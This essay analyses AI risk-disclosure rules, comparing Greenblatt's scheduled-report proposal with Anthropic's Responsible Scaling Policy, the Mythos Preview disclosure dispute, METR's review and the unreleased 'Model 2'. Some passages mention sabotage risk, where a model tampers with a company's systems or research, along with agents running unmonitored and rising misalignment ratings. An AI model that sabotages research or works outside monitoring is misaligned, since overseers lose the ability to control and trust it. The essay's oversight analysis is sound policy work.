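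The 15-week wait is well short of the gap that most worries Greenblatt, a lead of more than a year at the 2025 rate of progress. To build such a lead in 15 weeks, progress would have had to be about three and a half times as fast as in 2025 (365 ÷ 105). But the wait's length doesn't measure the gap in capability, which was unusually wide while it lasted because Mythos Preview improved on Anthropic's previous model by more than earlier releases had improved on their predecessors.

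The gap may have grown since then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story from 24 November citing more than two dozen sources, reports that staff at both companies fear some unreleased models are too dangerous to release. According to a summary of the story, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models…* (Faisal, 2026), these sources described internal systems far more capable than anything on the market. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, sell narrower products or stop training more powerful models. The accounts are anonymous and include no measurements, so they can't show whether the lead has reached a year. But they suggest that models companies never release are becoming a practical problem for rules tied to release.

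Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic won't use new models for research aimed at making future models more capable during "the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The wording leaves open whether the promise covers versions that staff use before training ends, as they did with Mythos Preview. It also allows staff to use the model for other work in those two weeks.

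Separately, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate.

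Forecasts suggest that the wait would have a modest effect and the training delay almost none. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone full automation by about two months.

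Anthropic has slowed both release and internal use, as *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends, but the wait before capabilities research lasts two weeks, while the pause on general releases has no fixed end. If Anthropic trains a better model during the pause, its staff could use it for months before the public can. A disclosure rule triggered only by general release would not require Anthropic to disclose anything about that model until the pause ended.

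## Rushed work, and Anthropic's trial of scheduled reports

Greenblatt predicts that release deadlines lead to rushed safety work and that a regular schedule would do better. There is some evidence on both points. Companies have published system cards at release for years, and since February 2026 Anthropic has also published risk reports on a schedule much like the one he wants.

### Evidence of rushing

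In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models for safety, down from months. OpenAI replied that its testing had become more efficient. The report fits Greenblatt's picture of a company that keeps its release date and accepts weaker work. But the pressure came from competition, and a company in a hurry might cut its tests short under any disclosure rule.

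Some companies missed the deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The deadline didn't stop either release, so by Greenblatt's definition the cards weren't tied to release. These cases therefore provide little evidence about how companies behave under a deadline they can't miss. The largest developers have had such a deadline only since SB 53 took effect in 2026.

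Anthropic has also published a safety document after a release. According to its *Sabotage Risk Report*, the company promised in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card to publish a separate report "shortly after the launch" on sabotage, the risk that the model would tamper with the company's systems or research. The report came out on 10 February 2026. This is close to Greenblatt's second choice, a deadline some time after release.

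Corrections to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview are weaker evidence of rushed work. The day after publishing the card, Anthropic removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos, and updated the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. Haste could explain such mistakes, but long documents tend to contain a few anyway, and none of the logged corrections changed the assessment of catastrophic risk.

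Regular deadlines can also lead to rushed work, as Anthropic found with its old three-month interval for full evaluations. It finished one round three days late, and Anthropic (2026) says the delay produced better evaluations. The episode partly supports Greenblatt, since the team could take the extra days.

### The schedule in version 3

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In section 3.1, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it also promises to publish a discussion of how a new model changes the analysis when it publicly deploys one significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It promises to do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use is "in scope".

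Anthropic has adjusted the definition of "in scope" several times. In version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, an internal model is in scope if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models it has already covered. Any model Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically in scope.

| | Greenblatt's proposal | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
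|---|---|---|
| Regular report | Every quarter | Every three to six months |
| Newly released model | Can wait for the next report | Needs its own analysis at public deployment if it is significantly more capable |
| Unreleased model | Included if staff have used it for longer than a set period and it is non-trivially more capable than any released model | Included if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks |
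| Permitted delay | Perhaps a few months | 30 days |
| Outside review | Independent experts review the report | Compulsory if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it |

Anthropic's policy is a hybrid. It keeps a trigger at release for large jumps in capability, which makes it stricter than Greenblatt's proposal in that respect, but its test for unreleased models is looser than his. The test relies on Anthropic's own judgment of whether a model poses "significantly" greater risks, whereas how long staff have used a model is a matter of record, and whether it outperforms the released models can at least be measured. Greenblatt set his own bar low because he expected companies to interpret a high one generously.

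### Why a report without penalties might be more candid

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, thinks the old policy put pressure on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic had concluded that a model crossed certain thresholds, it would have had to protect the model against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to do this in the time available without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as damaging. Everyone involved therefore had a strong reason to find that the model hadn't crossed those thresholds. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he says he felt the pressure.

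A risk report only has to describe the level of risk, whatever that is. Karnofsky expects people to write more honestly when a bad finding doesn't automatically force the company to stop. Greenblatt has a similar worry, that asking researchers to argue for a model's safety will distort their judgment. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision since February 2025, six months before Greenblatt's post, and there is no evidence that the post influenced it.

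Karnofsky was defending his own employer's decision to drop a burdensome commitment, so the right test of his prediction is the reports themselves. He concedes that little in the policy forces them to be good. He is relying on outsiders to compare companies' reports and embarrass the companies that write bad ones.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

The first test of the 30-day promise came on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect, when Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to its staff. Anthropic published its discussion of the model's risks 42 days later, on 7 April. The online post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* discusses whether this broke the policy.

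The post leaves open whether Anthropic broke its promise. The 30 days run from the day Anthropic determines that the model is in scope, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. If Anthropic had decided on the first day, the discussion would have been due in late March. If it decided on or after 8 March, or never did, it kept its promise. It is also unclear whether Mythos was in scope. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for previous models, and one can argue either way about whether that difference is "significant".

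It makes a stronger case about the other promise, which applies at public deployment. Anthropic cited that promise in the Mythos system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion, which suggests that it regarded the limited release of 7 April as a public deployment. But some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If giving access to a limited group of organisations counts as public deployment, it is hard to see why the earlier access didn't.

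A commenter on the post read the policy differently. In the ordinary sense of the words, a deployment is public only if the general public can use the model, and they couldn't. The paragraph in the system card might have been left over from an earlier plan for a general release. On this reading, Anthropic published its discussion before it had to, but the policy has no rule for a model that selected outsiders are using. California's definition of "deploy" avoids this gap because it also covers selected customers.

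The delay was short, and the discussion Anthropic eventually published was long and detailed, but outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its commitment. Greenblatt's rule would have been easier to check. By 31 March, staff had been using Mythos for 35 days, and it was clearly more capable than anything Anthropic had released. If the rule had set a period of 30 days and allowed no publication delay, the report for that quarter would have had to cover Mythos, a week before Anthropic's actual disclosure.

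Anthropic has revised the policy three times since that disclosure. Version 3.4 still counts the 30 days from the determination and sets no deadline for making that determination.

### The February report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, assesses the company's activities as a whole instead of a single model. It rates the risk as low or very low in each of four categories: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of threat from chemical and biological weapons.

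METR reviewed the part on automated research, which argues that Opus 4.6 and weaker models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of its ability to work autonomously, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

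The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen it, they could still have thought the chance was 40%, which is far too high to call the risk very low.

Five employees initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one. METR also thought the survey's wording might nudge people towards low answers. It further objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because AI could dramatically speed up research while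 humans still chose its direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any credible report that the model had automated a field of research during months of public use. In its earlier review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) also said that the model's weeks of public use without a major incident made it more confident.

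Public use supplied some of the reassurance that Anthropic's own evidence didn't, but scheduled reports on internal models can't rely on it because only the company's staff have used those models. A report on an unreleased model therefore needs either better internal evidence than a report on a released one or outside reviewers with enough access to test the model themselves.

The review was also slow. METR started on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions 52 days later, on 27 April, although reviewers should comment within 30 days under the policy. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. METR wants to drop the veto arrangement in future.

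By the time the review came out, the model it covered was no longer Anthropic's best. The February report was out of date the day Anthropic published it, because staff got access to Mythos Preview that same day. For the next six weeks, anyone relying on the report was reading about Opus 4.6 while Anthropic's employees used a much stronger model. Greenblatt's safety buffer is meant for this situation, but he assumed fairly continuous progress, and Mythos was an unusually large jump.

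### The August report

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August, just under six months after the first. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The report also revealed a model, which Anthropic called Model 2, that the company was using internally and didn't plan to release. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it was probably the best model in the world at the time. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but said the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A rule tied to release would never have required Anthropic to disclose anything about Model 2. This is the best evidence so far for Greenblatt's approach,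 since he proposed regular reports partly to reveal models like this.

The report also contained embarrassing material. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors, in a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). It also disclosed that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring, and that it had trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises AI companies, had doubted that the reports would be worth much. He now said he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to. He added that the company might still be leaving out the worst.

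He was less happy that the report covered events only up to 15 July, 30 days before publication. He remarked that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. Version 3.4 of the policy had introduced an allowance for this lag five weeks before the report came out. Anthropic explained that the allowance would make it easier to be thorough without having to add very recent developments at short notice. So scheduled reports had also involved a last-minute rush, which Anthropic relieved by letting the information be older.

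The lag adds to the interval between reports, so if Anthropic takes the full six months each time, readers could be relying on information seven months old by the time the next report appears. At the average rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 14 points a year, the best models would improve by roughly 8 points in those seven months (14 × 7/12), compared with 4.7 points under Greenblatt's quarterly schedule with a month for writing. Anthropic's promised updates on individual models should shorten the wait for the most important news, but the update on an internal model again depends on a determination that has no deadline.

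Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic's trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, though it could have. The report's misalignment section assessed only the models Anthropic already had, but Greenblatt wants reports to cover the near future too.

### Whether a report that blocks nothing has leverage

The most serious objection to this approach is that a company can publish an alarming report and carry on as before. Anthropic raised its risk rating in August, but Axios reported that the company wasn't slowing development broadly. Under older versions of Anthropic's policy, crossing a threshold was at least supposed to have consequences. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that the new version broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and identified flexibility as its basic design principle.

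Karnofsky replies that the old promises had less force than they appeared to. In his experience, people at Anthropic took safety goals seriously mainly because the company had declared them publicly and its leaders would be embarrassed to miss them. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, staff considering a change to those safeguards often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. A report can influence decisions this way without blocking anything, but the effect depends on people inside the company caring and readers noticing.

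In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the reports but notes that they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's trial is hard to interpret because the company moved its main risk assessment to a regular schedule and, at the same time, removed its promise to stop if the findings were bad. Greenblatt's argument about timing depends only on the schedule. A law could require quarterly reports and also let a regulator restrict a model if a report were inadequate. A release deadline gives less leverage than it seems to if nobody can reject the document, as under SB 53.

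The August report is consistent with Karnofsky's prediction about candour, but it is one report from one company, and Anthropic might have disclosed the same failures under the old policy. A better test would be a report whose candour seriously harmed the company, for example by leading customers or regulators to act against it.

### Reporting benchmark scores

In 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed that companies report their internal models' benchmark scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. A table of scores takes far less work than a full risk report, so staff would have less to rush. The 90-day limit would also keep a company from postponing disclosure indefinitely by deciding that no update was major.

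Both triggers matter. If the 90 days had started when Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, that limit alone would have let the company wait until 25 May, well after it announced the model. A prompt report would have depended on Anthropic treating the model as a major update, although in this case it would have been hard to deny that it was one.

The choice of benchmarks would matter even more. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equated with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A company that reported only the general index would have made Model 2 look like a routine improvement and left out evidence of a much bigger change in the work it could take over.
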